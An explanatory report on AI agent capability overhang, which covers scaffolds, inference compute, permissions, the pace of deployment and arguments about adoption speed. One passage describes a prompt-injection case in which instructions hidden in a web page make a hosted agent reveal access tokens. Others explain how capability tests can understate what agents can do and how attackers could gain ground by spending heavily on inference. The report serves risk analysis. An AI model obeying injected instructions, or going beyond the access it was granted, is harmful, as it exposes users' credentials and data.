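# Capability overhang and the speed of AI agent deployment: can tools built on existing models create large risks before the next model?

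## What an AI agent is made of, and what "overhang" means

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model is a trained neural network that continues the text it is given. It is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer fixes when training ends. The software around the model, called a scaffold or harness, provides tools, memory and a loop that lets the model act repeatedly. A programmer can rewrite the scaffold in an afternoon.

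Capability overhang is the gap between what an existing model could do with the best software built around it and what people have got it to do so far. Some researchers argue that this gap, combined with how quickly people deploy agents, could cause large and unexpected harm without a new breakthrough in training. Others reply that the model still limits what an agent can do, that firms adopt new tools slowly, or that early deployment makes the world safer because problems surface while they are small. Much of the disagreement is about which parts of an agent can change quickly, and some of it arises because writers use "overhang" to mean different things.

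### How an agent works

Researchers don't agree on what an agent is. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions such as running code or sending messages. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Anthropic's policy staff, uses a stricter definition: the model must direct its own steps instead of following a fixed script. The basic loop is the same under both definitions.

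*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes that loop for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. In its example, a user asks the agent to add an architecture diagram to a README, the text file that introduces a software project.

The scaffold puts the user's request at the end of a long prompt, after general instructions, a list of available tools (one runs commands on the user's computer, another keeps a plan, another searches the web), a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, any standing instructions from the user, and the name of the current folder. The scaffold sends all of this to the model, which can return either a final message for the user or a request to use a tool. Here it returns a request to run the command that prints the README.

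The model cannot run the command itself, so it writes text that names a tool and fills in the details. The scaffold reads that text, runs the command on the user's machine, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. Since the prompt now includes the file's contents, the model can request a further step, such as writing a new version that includes the diagram, and the scaffold carries that out too. The loop ends when the model returns a message instead of a tool request, in this case saying that the diagram is in place. In Bolin's example, the user then objects that the diagram lacks a bike shed, and a second round begins with the full history included in the prompt.

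Codex resends the history because the model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle in one call, and an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill it. Codex then replaces the history with a much shorter version, which engineers call compaction. Whether an agent can work for hours therefore depends partly on how well its scaffold manages the history.

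### What can change while the model stays the same

Companies use "harness" loosely. *Trustworthy agents in practice* reserves the word for the instructions and guardrails and lists tools separately, while Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) includes the loop, the tools and the management of context. This report uses "scaffold" in the wider sense. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026), a report for the United Nations University, divides a working agent system into eight layers, only one of which is the choice of model. The six changeable factors that matter most for overhang are tools, memory, inference compute (the computation used to run a model rather than train it), the number of copies, permissions, and the data and accounts the agent can reach.

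A new tool immediately expands what an agent can do. Anthropic points out that without expense software, Claude can read a receipt but cannot file it. A new tool can also weaken the restrictions on an agent. Codex confines its own command tool to a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, but Bolin notes that tools added from elsewhere run outside that sandbox and must enforce their own limits. Memory can be as simple as a text file that the scaffold inserts into every prompt, so an organisation can change an agent's behaviour by editing the file, with no retraining.

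An operator can spend more on inference compute to get better answers from the same weights. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes a technique in which the system generates a hundred candidate solutions to a maths problem and a second program picks the most promising. This costs about two hundred times as much to run as a single attempt. The operator can instead spend the same money on running more copies at once, limited only by hardware and cost. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains how the company rebuilt its hosted agent service partly for this purpose. It separated the loop from the workspace in which code runs, so that adding agents meant starting more loops and attaching workspaces only where needed. One agent can now operate several workspaces and hand them to another.

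Permissions and accounts determine how much an agent can affect outside the computer. The same agent can reach different files on a company laptop than on someone's phone, and the stakes differ too. An agent's access can also expand quickly. Anthropic's engineers wrote in 2026 that they routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which they would have refused outright a year earlier. The models also improved during that year, so this example doesn't show that access grew independently of the model.

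Fine-tuning is a short extra round of training on selected examples. Although it changes the model's weights, Davidson and colleagues group it with tools and prompting, because it typically costs under 1 per cent of the original training and many more people can afford it. That grouping is useful here because this section separates improvements that need a better base model, meaning the product of the large and expensive training run, from those that do not. Improvements that do not need one are called non-model gains.

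Model and scaffold also interact, which complicates "holding the model fixed." Anthropic's engineers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up work too early as it neared the end of its context window, so they added resets to the scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 did not do this, and the resets became useless. The engineers had also begun with a single workspace per agent because earlier models could not handle several. A scaffold may therefore stop being useful when the next model arrives, or only become useful then.

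### Four meanings of "overhang"

The oldest meaning of "overhang" concerns computer chips. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, describes an argument he and Carl Shulman had presented at a conference. If human-level AI is held up by missing ideas rather than missing hardware, chips keep getting cheaper while researchers look for the ideas. When the software finally works, there is far more computing power than one such system needs, so its owners can immediately run many copies, or faster and larger versions. Sandberg and Shulman called this a hardware overhang and expected it to make any runaway improvement of AI by AI sudden. If hardware is the bottleneck instead, the first system uses nearly all the computing power its builders can afford, and further growth has to wait for more chips. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang*, a reference page on AI forecasting, defines the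 term the same way.

After GPT-4's release in 2023, "overhang" also came to describe a gap between a model's own abilities. *The Agency Overhang*, an essay from that year, observes that GPT-4 did very well on tasks a person can solve quickly and badly on plans with many steps. It argues that if better training or scaffolding supplied the missing planning ability within weeks or months, a fairly harmless system could become dangerous before people had adjusted. The essay, prompted in part by an early open-source scaffold called AutoGPT, concludes that testing a model without a scaffold does not show that the model is safe with one. It proposes that developers stop training more powerful models, and it warns against rushing to build agents to use up the overhang.

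Whether training or scaffolding closes the gap is central to the dispute over deployment speed, though the essay treats it as unimportant. If the missing ability comes from another large training run, the danger arrives with a new model, and rules about new models could catch it. Only gains that someone can get from a model already in use support the claim that existing models are enough to create large risks. Davidson and colleagues isolate these gains, sorting the ways of improving a finished model into five kinds (tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several solutions, and better data for fine-tuning) and stressing that many people can work on them cheaply.

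In January 2026 OpenAI gave the phrase "capability overhang" a commercial and economic meaning. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines it as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. The company's wording shifted within the same week, and *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines it as the gap between what the systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. Osborne (2026), who heads the company's programme for governments, describes it in *How countries can end the capability overhang* as the gap between those who take advantage of the tools and everybody else. These are different quantities, because a country could close the gap between its heavy and light users while all of them still used the tools far below their capabilities. OpenAI's own estimate compares heavy users of ChatGPT with typical ones, and the company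 concedes that this is an imperfect stand-in for the gap between typical use and what the tools can actually do. All three versions treat the overhang as a waste to be ended, whereas *The Agency Overhang* had described a danger. "Usage gap" is a clearer name for the overhang in OpenAI's sense.

A month later Anthropic introduced "deployment overhang" for the gap between the autonomy that models can handle and the autonomy they exercise in practice. The term concerns how long people let an agent run and how much they let it do without asking, more than how skilled the agent is. Anthropic inferred the gap partly from the longest uninterrupted runs of its programming agent, which lengthened steadily across several model releases instead of jumping with each one.

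From here on, "capability overhang" refers only to capability in an existing model that current tools don't draw out. Nobody can measure it directly, because nobody knows what the best possible tools would be. It becomes apparent in hindsight, when a new scaffold raises an old model's performance. The other kinds of overhang affect what happens after such a discovery. If a programmer published a scaffold that let an existing model find security flaws far more reliably, spare hardware would determine how many copies could run that week. The usage gap would determine how many attackers and defenders took up the new method, and the deployment overhang would leave room for them to let it run unsupervised. Slow adoption could keep the damage from a large capability overhang small. An agent with no untapped capability could still do a good deal of damage if a million people gave it their passwords.

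### When deployment speed is a separate risk

Deployment speed is how fast people build scaffolds, start copies and give agents access and authority. It counts as a distinct source of risk if it passes a test with two parts:

(a) changing it while holding the model fixed changes expected harm, meaning the harm of each possible outcome weighted by its probability; and

(b) measures aimed only at new models would leave that harm in place.

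Anthropic's hosted agents provide evidence for part (a). In the first design, code written by the model ran in the same container as the access tokens for other services. An attacker could hide instructions in a web page or file that the agent would read (prompt injection), and those instructions only had to make the model reveal the contents of its environment. The engineers then moved the tokens to where that code could not reach them, which lowered the risk for any given model. This example shows the effect of configuration, but not of deployment speed. Fast deployment adds harm when a faulty design spreads to many users before anyone finds and fixes the fault. It could also reduce harm if wide early use reveals the fault sooner.

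Part (b) is easier to assume than to establish. Liu argues that controls on the model alone cannot readily manage the risks of a scaffold, because those risks arise where a model's output becomes an outside action. Liu supports this with a catalogue of failure types, but does not measure how much harm model-level controls would prevent. Some of these controls do help. For example, developers train models to recognise injected instructions, which protects users under many different scaffolds. Davidson and colleagues also propose a "safety buffer", in which developers would apply protective measures at capability levels below those they consider dangerous, to leave room for later improvements in tools. If such a buffer would have covered a given harm, the harm fails part (b), even if it was triggered by a scaffold released months after the model. Harm from an open-weight model, one that anyone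 can download and modify, is more likely to pass, because a rule about the next model would not remove existing copies of the last one.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures agents' abilities by "time horizon", the length of the tasks a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a human. METR (2026) found that time horizons had grown exponentially through 2025. As of December 2026, agents built on the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They work alone or in large teams and write most of the code at the leading AI companies.

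## The argument that tools built on existing models create their own risk

The case for treating deployment as a source of risk in itself rests on five premises, which different writers have defended in different combinations:

1. Existing models hold abilities that nobody has yet drawn out of them.
2. Drawing out those abilities costs far less than training a new model, so many people can try it.
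3. Once somebody publishes a scaffold that works, anyone can copy it.
4. Users give agents real authority over their files, accounts and money.
5. Defenders, and the evaluators who test models for dangerous abilities, find out late.

If all five hold, harm from AI can rise sharply between one model and the next, and a check on new models would not catch it.

The conclusion doesn't need all of these premises. Suppose somebody builds a scaffold that lets an existing model break into hospital networks. That requires untapped capability and a cheap way of drawing it out, but it doesn't require trusting users, because attackers can run the agent on their own machines. Even without untapped capability, an agent with access to more systems can do more damage through ordinary mistakes. So the argument needs either premises 1 and 2 together or premise 4 alone. In both cases it also needs premise 5,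 since defenders who saw the danger coming could often fix the vulnerability or restrict access first. Free copying (premise 3) increases the number of people who can do harm, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it, because one well-funded group with a secret scaffold could do a lot of damage.

### Abilities that nobody has drawn out

*The Agency Overhang* used the scaffolds of 2023, such as AutoGPT, as evidence that existing models had unused capability. These scaffolds split planning into separate steps, such as writing to memory and judging whether the last action had worked, which the essay presented as a sign that GPT-4 had a good deal of planning ability that ordinary use didn't reveal. The scaffolds were also designed to accept any base model, so work done for one model could carry over to the next. The essay also raised the more speculative possibility that a model that writes good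 code could improve its own scaffold, then use the improved scaffold to improve it again. Limits on computing power would do little to stop this, since rewriting a scaffold takes no large training run. The essay described this as unlikely to achieve much at the time, because agents were far worse programmers than people.

A research proposal from November 2024, *Agency overhang as a proxy for Sharp left turn*, uses "overhang" only for gains from better elicitation and scaffolding, which is the sense relevant to this argument. *LLMs as a planning overhang* uses the word in a related sense. It describes another way a harmless model could add to the danger, in which a later agent with its own goals but little skill at planning consults the model.

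Agents have become much better programmers since 2023. *The Overhang* (Mollick, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, turned Zork, a text-only adventure game from 1977, into a playable 3D action game. Mollick, a business school professor who tests AI tools and writes about them, also discovered that the model could operate Blender, a complicated 3D modelling program, when he asked for a trailer for his book and the model used Blender without being told to. If someone with his experience didn't know the model could do this, other people probably didn't either. But the model was new, so his surprise is only weak evidence that older models have many undiscovered abilities.

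A model that became far more useful after its release would be better evidence. *Frontier Overhangs* (Thompson, 2026) offers a possible example in Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Thompson, a business analyst, credits the model's sudden usefulness to changes in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming scaffold, rather than to the model, but he gives no measurements. He had also concluded from this case that the best agents need a model and scaffold designed together, which would make scaffolds harder to copy than premise 3 assumes. He became less sure of this after building his own scaffold, which he found very difficult but possible.

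### Why safety thresholds can trigger too late

AI companies' safety policies typically require stronger protections once a model's measured ability reaches a set threshold. Some critics object that this works only if the measurements come close to what the model can actually do. If a model has abilities past the threshold that no one has yet drawn out, it is dangerous before any test shows it.

These critics expect models to have undiscovered abilities because companies race to build the next model and spend comparatively little time exploring the current one. To be sure of a model's limits, testers would have to get more out of it than today's engineers and everyone who works on it later. People also tend to assume that unknown abilities don't exist, so they would mostly underestimate what a model can do. Studying these hidden abilities is also risky, because a technique that brings them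 out in an old model will probably work on new ones. Others reply that recent training methods already draw out most of what a model can do.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has found that tests can understate an agent's abilities when they limit its tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares agents' results under different limits. For the strongest models, the time horizon on hacking tasks, at 80 per cent reliability, rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 when the limit rose from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. If a policy set its threshold at eight hours (an invented figure), tests with the smaller limit would put the model below it, even though any customer willing to pay for the larger limit would have an agent above it.

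A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, so it hides the results that matter most for such a threshold. AISI also found that newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones. The extra computation helped most on tasks where an agent could check its own work, such as hacking and programming. But on a set of health questions, every model's performance levelled off within its usual token limit. AISI now tests at several limits, so evaluators can narrow this particular gap once they know about it.

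Other faults appear only when people use a system, however much the evaluator spends on testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a study in which researchers fine-tuned models to sound warm or empathetic. The altered models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. A company that wanted a friendlier chatbot could make the same change without noticing the increase in errors.

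### Gains from outside the base model

The most developed version of the argument is *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. The paper sorts non-model gains by what people add to the model.

**Inference gain** comes from using more inference compute, and it can let small models catch up with large ones. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, performed about as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini when researchers had it repeatedly merge its own draft answers into better ones. DeepSeek-V3.2, also open-weight, beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. This matters for safety because a company that runs a model on its own servers can block requests and ban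 users, but no one can do that once people run an open-weight model on their own computers.

Inference gain still depends partly on training, though. Extra computation during inference did little for earlier models. It began to help after developers used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training process strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward.

**Systems gain** comes from tools, scaffolds, elaborate prompts and fine-tuning for a narrow use. Goemans and colleagues accept that most products built on AI models don't push the limits of what AI can do, but they worry about the few that do. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which gives a model a code browser and a debugger, was the first language-model agent to discover a zero-day, a security flaw unknown to the people who maintain the software. Google DeepMind built Big Sleep itself, but outside teams have also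 built systems that help find flaws automatically.

Developing a complex scaffold takes expertise and some computing power, but copying one requires neither. This makes scaffolds harder to control than a model's weights, which a company can keep private. People already have ways to share such tools. In January 2026, the programmer Simon Willison reported that users of OpenClaw, an open-source agent then two months old, were sharing thousands of add-ons for it.

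**Asset gain** comes from giving a model something its developers and testers don't have, such as a government's list of undisclosed software flaws or data on unpublished pathogens. It supports the premise about late discovery, because testers can't try a model with data that somebody else keeps secret. It doesn't support the premise that many people can draw out hidden ability, since few hold such assets. Goemans and colleagues say they don't know how large the gain would be. Specialised data sets have sometimes improved models as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would, they note, but that figure comes from published research, not secret data.

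Goemans and colleagues add three developments that could matter more in future:

- **Embodiment** puts a model in control of a robot, where a false belief or a user's trick can cause a physical accident.
- **Continual learning** would let a model's weights keep changing after release. Current models mostly don't do this, because learning new tasks tends to erase old skills. A model that did could drift away from the behaviour its developer had tested.
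- **Diffusion effects** arise when very many AI systems operate side by side. If one or two models dominate the market, a subtle flaw in them turns up everywhere, a situation known as monoculture. If agents fill connected systems such as financial markets, one failure can set off a cascade of others. None of this requires any single agent to become more capable.

All these changes strain model-level governance, the rules and company policies that depend on what a model can do. Goemans and colleagues describe three ways it breaks down. In *elicitation failure*, developers find it harder to discover what others will be able to do with their model. In *mitigation failure*, developers find a dangerous ability but have trouble containing it, as with an open-weight model. *Overhang cost* is the expected harm from failing to find an ability. It can grow even when testing gets no worse, for instance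 because more people can exploit what the testers missed. Goemans and colleagues concentrate on elicitation failure, and want governments and companies to add rules for agents, organisations and cloud providers to the existing rules for models.

One objection is that the base model still sets the limit, and Big Sleep and other well-known scaffolds did rely on the strongest, or nearly the strongest, models of their time. Goemans and colleagues reply that even if the upper limit doesn't move, more people will be able to reach dangerous levels of capability below it. The reply is reasonable, but it changes which premises their argument needs. Scaffolds no longer have to produce abilities that leading developers have never seen. Premise 3, which the bare conclusion could do without, becomes essential because this version depends on tools being cheap and easy to copy.

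In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) makes much the same argument and adds that developers can compress abilities that once needed a data centre into models small enough for consumer hardware. A compressed model is technically a new model, but it may need so little training that rules about large training runs would never apply to it. Ansari goes further than Goemans and colleagues in calling it "empirically false" that training compute determines capability at the frontier. The evidence above supports the weaker claim that training compute alone doesn't determine it.

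### Authority and scale

Agents can also do more harm without becoming more capable. Lorica (2026) argues in *The model may not be your biggest risk* that a mediocre model with broad permission to change data can be more dangerous than a stronger, tightly confined one. Deleting a company's customer records, for example, takes very little intelligence. Users seem to grant agents more freedom with practice. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code let it act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent.

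Mollick thinks that GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 are already enough to transform large parts of the economy, and that they can reliably do weeks of human work with proper guidance and a good scaffold. He uses "capability overhang" to mean the usage gap, which he sees as an opportunity for people who bring expertise and taste to their work with AI. His evidence is his own projects, in which he chose the task, spotted the mistakes and asked for second versions. These projects make it plausible that a great deal could change without another model, but they don't show how fast it would happen or how much harm would come with it.

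If the argument is right, slowing the development of new models would only partly reduce the risk. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for such a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) so that work on preventing risks could catch up. Underhill (2026), in *AI Slowdown Debate Leaves Security Teams With a Bigger Problem*, replies that security teams would still have to secure the agents already running. Thompson expects slower progress to shrink the overhangs. Thompson and Underhill could both be right. The overhangs would shrink because people were getting more out of existing models and using them more, and the risk from those models could keep rising in the meantime. A slowdown would give both defenders and attackers more time.

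### A worked example

An invented example shows how harm can grow with use alone. Suppose that agents take a million actions a day and that 0.8 per cent of these are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That share matches Anthropic's estimate for agents that use its models; every other number here is made up. Suppose also that one irreversible action in 10,000 goes badly wrong. The expected number of bad outcomes is then

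1,000,000 × 0.008 × 0.0001 = 0.8 a day,

or about 290 a year. If people use agents ten times as much, the same model produces 8 bad outcomes a day, or about 2,900 a year. If users also grow more trusting, and the irreversible share doubles to 1.6 per cent, the figure is 16 a day. Nobody has trained a new model in the meantime, and a test of the old one would give the same result as before.

This sum gives only an average, which doesn't show whether failures are correlated. In the case of 8 bad outcomes a day from 80,000 irreversible actions, if each action fails independently, the daily count stays fairly close to 8 and exceeds 20 about once in 29 years. But the failures could instead come from one fault shared by all the agents, which does nothing on 999 days out of 1,000 and ruins a tenth of all irreversible actions on the remaining day. The average would still be 8 a day, but there would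 be 8,000 bad outcomes at once about every three years. People who can clean up after 8 failures a day may be unable to handle that many. Monoculture makes this second pattern more likely.

The sum also fails for deliberate misuse. An accident rate of one in 10,000 doesn't measure how often attackers succeed, because they choose the actions that do damage and keep trying until one works. If attackers took 100 of the 10 million daily actions and half succeeded, they would add 50 bad outcomes a day, about six times the number of accidents. A better scaffold could raise their success rate even if use did not increase. Attackers also pick valuable targets, and the sum leaves out severity, so an email to the wrong customer counts the same as a wiped hospital database.

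Safeguards that improve with use would lower the numbers. *Will AI Harm Us?* (Skorburg, 2026) gives the example of Waymo, the driverless taxi company, which began in a small, sunny part of suburban Phoenix and used data from real roads to train better driving models. By June 2026 its cars had covered more than 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. But Waymo retrained its models along the way, so its record doesn't show how much safeguards can improve the safety of a model that isn't retrained. Skorburg also thinks that language-model agents, unlike Waymo's cars, reached the public when their abilities were far ahead of their reliability.

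People learn to supervise agents better with experience. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer steps in advance than new users but interrupt it more often, in around 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent. It also estimated that 80 per cent of the agent actions it sampled came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. To hold bad outcomes at 0.8 a day while use rises tenfold, operators would have to cut the failure rate from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000. Experience might achieve that for common mistakes, but it would help much less with a shared fault that occurs one day in a thousand, because operators would have no failures to learn from until it occurred.

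## The arguments that the model sets the limit and that adoption is slow

Two groups of critics doubt that existing models could cause a sudden rise in harm. One thinks a model has little hidden ability left by the time its developer releases it, so large improvements have to wait for the next model. The other thinks that even if existing models have much untapped ability, it can change the world only as fast as people and institutions reorganise around AI, which takes decades however good the models get.

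### The case that the model sets the limit

When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, nobody knew most of what it could do. OpenAI had trained it to continue text, and users found by trial and error which prompts produced a translation or a working program. Developers now add a long stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as maths and programming problems. This teaches models habits that prompts and scaffolds used to supply, such as checking a result or trying another approach after an error. According to the model-limit argument, reinforcement learning has already drawn out most of the ability that is easy to reach, and the capability overhang has stayed level or shrunk since GPT-4.

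More ability may remain hidden in tasks whose results are hard to check, such as managing a shop, because developers can't easily reward a model for doing them well. Supporters of the argument set a rough ceiling by assuming that, with enough effort, somebody could get the model to do these tasks as well as the ones it was trained on. If a hypothetical model could finish four-hour programming jobs, a cautious evaluator would plan for an agent that can finish four-hour office jobs, even if current office agents go wrong after twenty minutes. This is a sensible planning rule, but it can't rule out an ability that nobody has thought to compare with programming.

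Supporters also cite METR (2024), which tried different scaffolds on several OpenAI models, including the raw pretrained GPT-4 and two later versions. METR's engineers put a lot of work into their scaffolds, which beat many commercial ones on METR's own tests, but the scaffolds improved performance far less than OpenAI's further training did. Supporters conclude that waiting six months for a better-trained model may well help more than using the best scaffold available in three years.

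In the same study, METR found that a standard agent scaffold called ReAct performed very poorly until the engineers added code to shorten long outputs and stop commands that ran too long. Fixes like these take little work, but once everybody has made them, the next ones may be harder to find. METR's experience therefore fits a pattern of large early gains from scaffolds followed by smaller ones, at least in programming.

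Supporters of the model-limit argument accept that very heavy spending on inference compute, at or above the cost of paying a person to do the work, could get results that models will otherwise reach only 6 to 12 months later, but they consider this too expensive to matter much. They also object to counting every improvement from prompting as the model's own ability, because a programmer who has to write pages of instructions for each new task is doing some of the thinking. This objection is weaker when the same instructions work for many tasks, since one person can write them and everyone else can copy them.

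Their argument is most convincing in programming, where AI companies have a strong commercial reason to improve models and scaffolds together. It is weaker where companies have had less reason to do so. For example, when Anthropic had Claude run a small shop, it thought many of Claude's mistakes came from a lack of careful prompts and easy-to-use business tools. Some supporters also find it plausible that a determined effort could get much more help with biological weapons out of existing models, though no company has a commercial reason to find out how much. If so, open-weight models would be more dangerous than they appear.

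Goemans and colleagues answer the model-limit argument by pointing to the growing number of people able to do harm. They also expect the value of scaffolds to change as models improve. Simple additions, such as a search tool, help less once a model is broadly competent, but complex systems with many tools and repeated rounds of work can gain more from a strong model than from a weak one. If this is right, a better model raises the limit and also increases what complex scaffolds can add, so the arrival of the next model is no reason to expect the overhang to disappear.

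### Can the model-limit argument explain harm from older models?

If a model does more harm a year after its release than in its first month, the model-limit argument has trouble explaining the increase, since the weights haven't changed. Supporters of the argument can reply that the model was always able to do this harm and people took time to cause it. That reply fairly defends the claim about ability, but it also accepts that harm can grow without a new model, because a test at release would have examined the same model that later did the damage. The argument covers what one agent can do, but not how many people run it or what they connect it to.

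The rise of OpenClaw, the open-source agent, shows how hard it is to separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. A newsletter article, *OpenClaw (aka Clawdbot) and the AI Threshold Effect*, gives most of the credit to Claude Opus 4.5. It says the model crossed a threshold because it could chain tools together and recover from errors well enough to be fairly reliable, and OpenClaw connected it to messaging apps and calendars. The article adds that after the model's release people increasingly used Claude Code for jobs unrelated to programming, such as organising folders, which led Anthropic to build a less technical product called Cowork. Thompson, as described earlier, instead attributed the same model's usefulness to changes in Claude Code. Settling this would require running the new model in the old scaffold and the old model in the new one.

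If usefulness does have a threshold, small improvements near it can have large effects. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and a mistake at any step ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will finish

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36 per cent

of its tasks. At 99 per cent a step, it will finish 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82 per cent. A better model could supply that improvement, and so could a scaffold that caught four out of five errors before they did any damage. But if the model got each step right only half the time, the same scaffold would raise it to 90 per cent a step, and the agent would still fail at nearly nine tasks in ten. The numbers are invented and real agents can often recover from mistakes. Still, the example shows how the model can set the limit while a scaffold decides whether an older model is dangerous in practice.

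### The case that adoption is slow

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best-known case for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which transformed society but did so through a long process. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, divide that process into four stages and illustrate each one:

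1. Researchers develop a method, such as the large language model.
2. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor with AI built in.
3. Early adopters start to use the products, for instance to make simple apps for themselves.
4. People and institutions adapt, which in this example could lead to extremely personalised software.

Each stage has its own speed limit, and Narayanan and Kapoor explain some of these limits in a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. Developers need time to turn a capable model into a useful product, and users need time to learn what the product is good for. The last stage is the least predictable, because it often requires many people to agree on new rules or ways of working. For example, air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone involved can see the drawbacks of the delay.

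Adoption is slower still where mistakes can kill people. A Prospect magazine article on Narayanan and Kapoor's work describes how hospital systems for predicting conditions such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, often fail in real use. Self-driving cars took far longer than their makers expected because roads produce so many unusual situations. Developers discover such cases mainly by operating in the real world, but they can't operate widely until they have dealt with enough of them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to take decades to transform most fields. They also think laws against the catastrophic risks of much more advanced AI would be premature, as a review in the law journal Jotwell notes, because legislators would aim at the wrong problems.

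According to their guide, hardly anyone was using OpenAI's "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, nearly a year after the first ones were released. Use of these models rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5 with a switch that automatically chose the right kind of model. Users had been slow to learn about an ability that was already available, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, but one product change removed the need to learn about it and reached a huge number of people at once.

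Benedict Evans, a technology analyst, doubts that the usage gap is a sign of unused capability. In early 2026 ChatGPT had 800 to 900 million weekly users, but only 5 per cent of them paid, and 80 per cent had sent fewer than 1,000 messages during 2025. Evans writes in *How will OpenAI compete?* that OpenAI's talk of the gap seems like a way to avoid admitting that it lacks "product-market fit", a product that clearly meets a need people have. People who can't think of anything to ask a chatbot in a given week may not have more to ask a better one.

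Evans is also sceptical of agents that would order groceries or book a house viewing through many companies' services. Such an agent soon runs into an exception that requires the original website and a human decision. The companies also have reason to resist, because they want to deal with customers directly. Instacart, a grocery delivery company, makes all its profit from advertisements, which someone using an agent might never see.

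Evans is right that a usage gap doesn't prove a capability overhang. How little people use a tool isn't evidence of what a better scaffold could do with the same model. But his figures support a weaker conclusion about people's habits than he draws. He suggests that people who send ChatGPT fewer than a thousand messages a year open it a couple of times a week at most, but a thousand a year is nearly three a day, so some of them could be using it every day. And if a chat window is the wrong product, as he suspects, somebody could close much of the usage gap by inventing the right one, perhaps quickly and without any change to the model.

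### Individuals and attackers who don't wait

Individuals can adopt an agent without an institution's approval. Willison (2026), in *Andrej Karpathy talks about "Claws"*, quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who bought a small desktop computer to experiment with personal agents like OpenClaw. The shop assistant told him the machines were "selling like hotcakes". Karpathy was wary of running OpenClaw and more interested in NanoClaw, an alternative whose core has about 4,000 lines of code. This is only an anecdote, but it shows how few of the usual delays apply when one person is the buyer, the user and the one who sets the permissions.

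Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) explains why the web, too, spread quickly. Homes and offices already had computers, and many had modems for email and online services, so people could use the web with equipment they owned. Agents can similarly use the files, email accounts and payment services that already exist, and a user only has to connect them.

Narayanan and Kapoor can fit this into their scheme, since individual experiments belong to the third stage and the slow reorganisation of firms and laws to the fourth. But many harms can happen at the third stage. An employee can connect a personal agent to a work account without the company deciding to buy it, and the agent can leak a customer list long before the company changes how it works. The slow-adoption argument is therefore much more useful for predicting average effects on the economy than for predicting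 how much damage the fastest adopters could do.

Slow average effects are also weak evidence of what will come later. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but criticizes them for moving too easily from "the effects arrive gradually" to "AI is continuous with past technologies".

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that criminals and spies have even less reason to wait. In their later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, only the argument about jobs depends on slow adoption. They base their argument about misuse on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on what society does to prepare. Their work therefore does not show that slow adoption protects anyone from a cyberattack.

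Kapoor and Narayanan prefer to address misuse through resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, rather than nonproliferation, which restricts access to models to keep dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them. Nonproliferation worked to some extent for nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such physical bottleneck, and Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. Governments would need increasingly intrusive controls on research and publication to maintain even that delay, and a cheaper way to train models could suddenly make those controls ineffective. A resilience measure such as screening orders for synthetic DNA works whether an attacker used a new model, an old model with a new scaffold, or a textbook.

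The delay of a few months looks even shorter given the model-limit argument's own estimate of the gain from heavy inference spending. Suppose the best open-weight model is four months behind the frontier, and an attacker spends enough on inference to gain the equivalent of six months. On tasks where extra computation helps, the attacker then has a system two months ahead of the best model as most people run it. The cost would rule this out for ordinary fraud and make it impractical for everyday office work, but an attacker who needs the advantage only once, against a bank or a government, might accept it. A defender with the newest model could also spend heavily.

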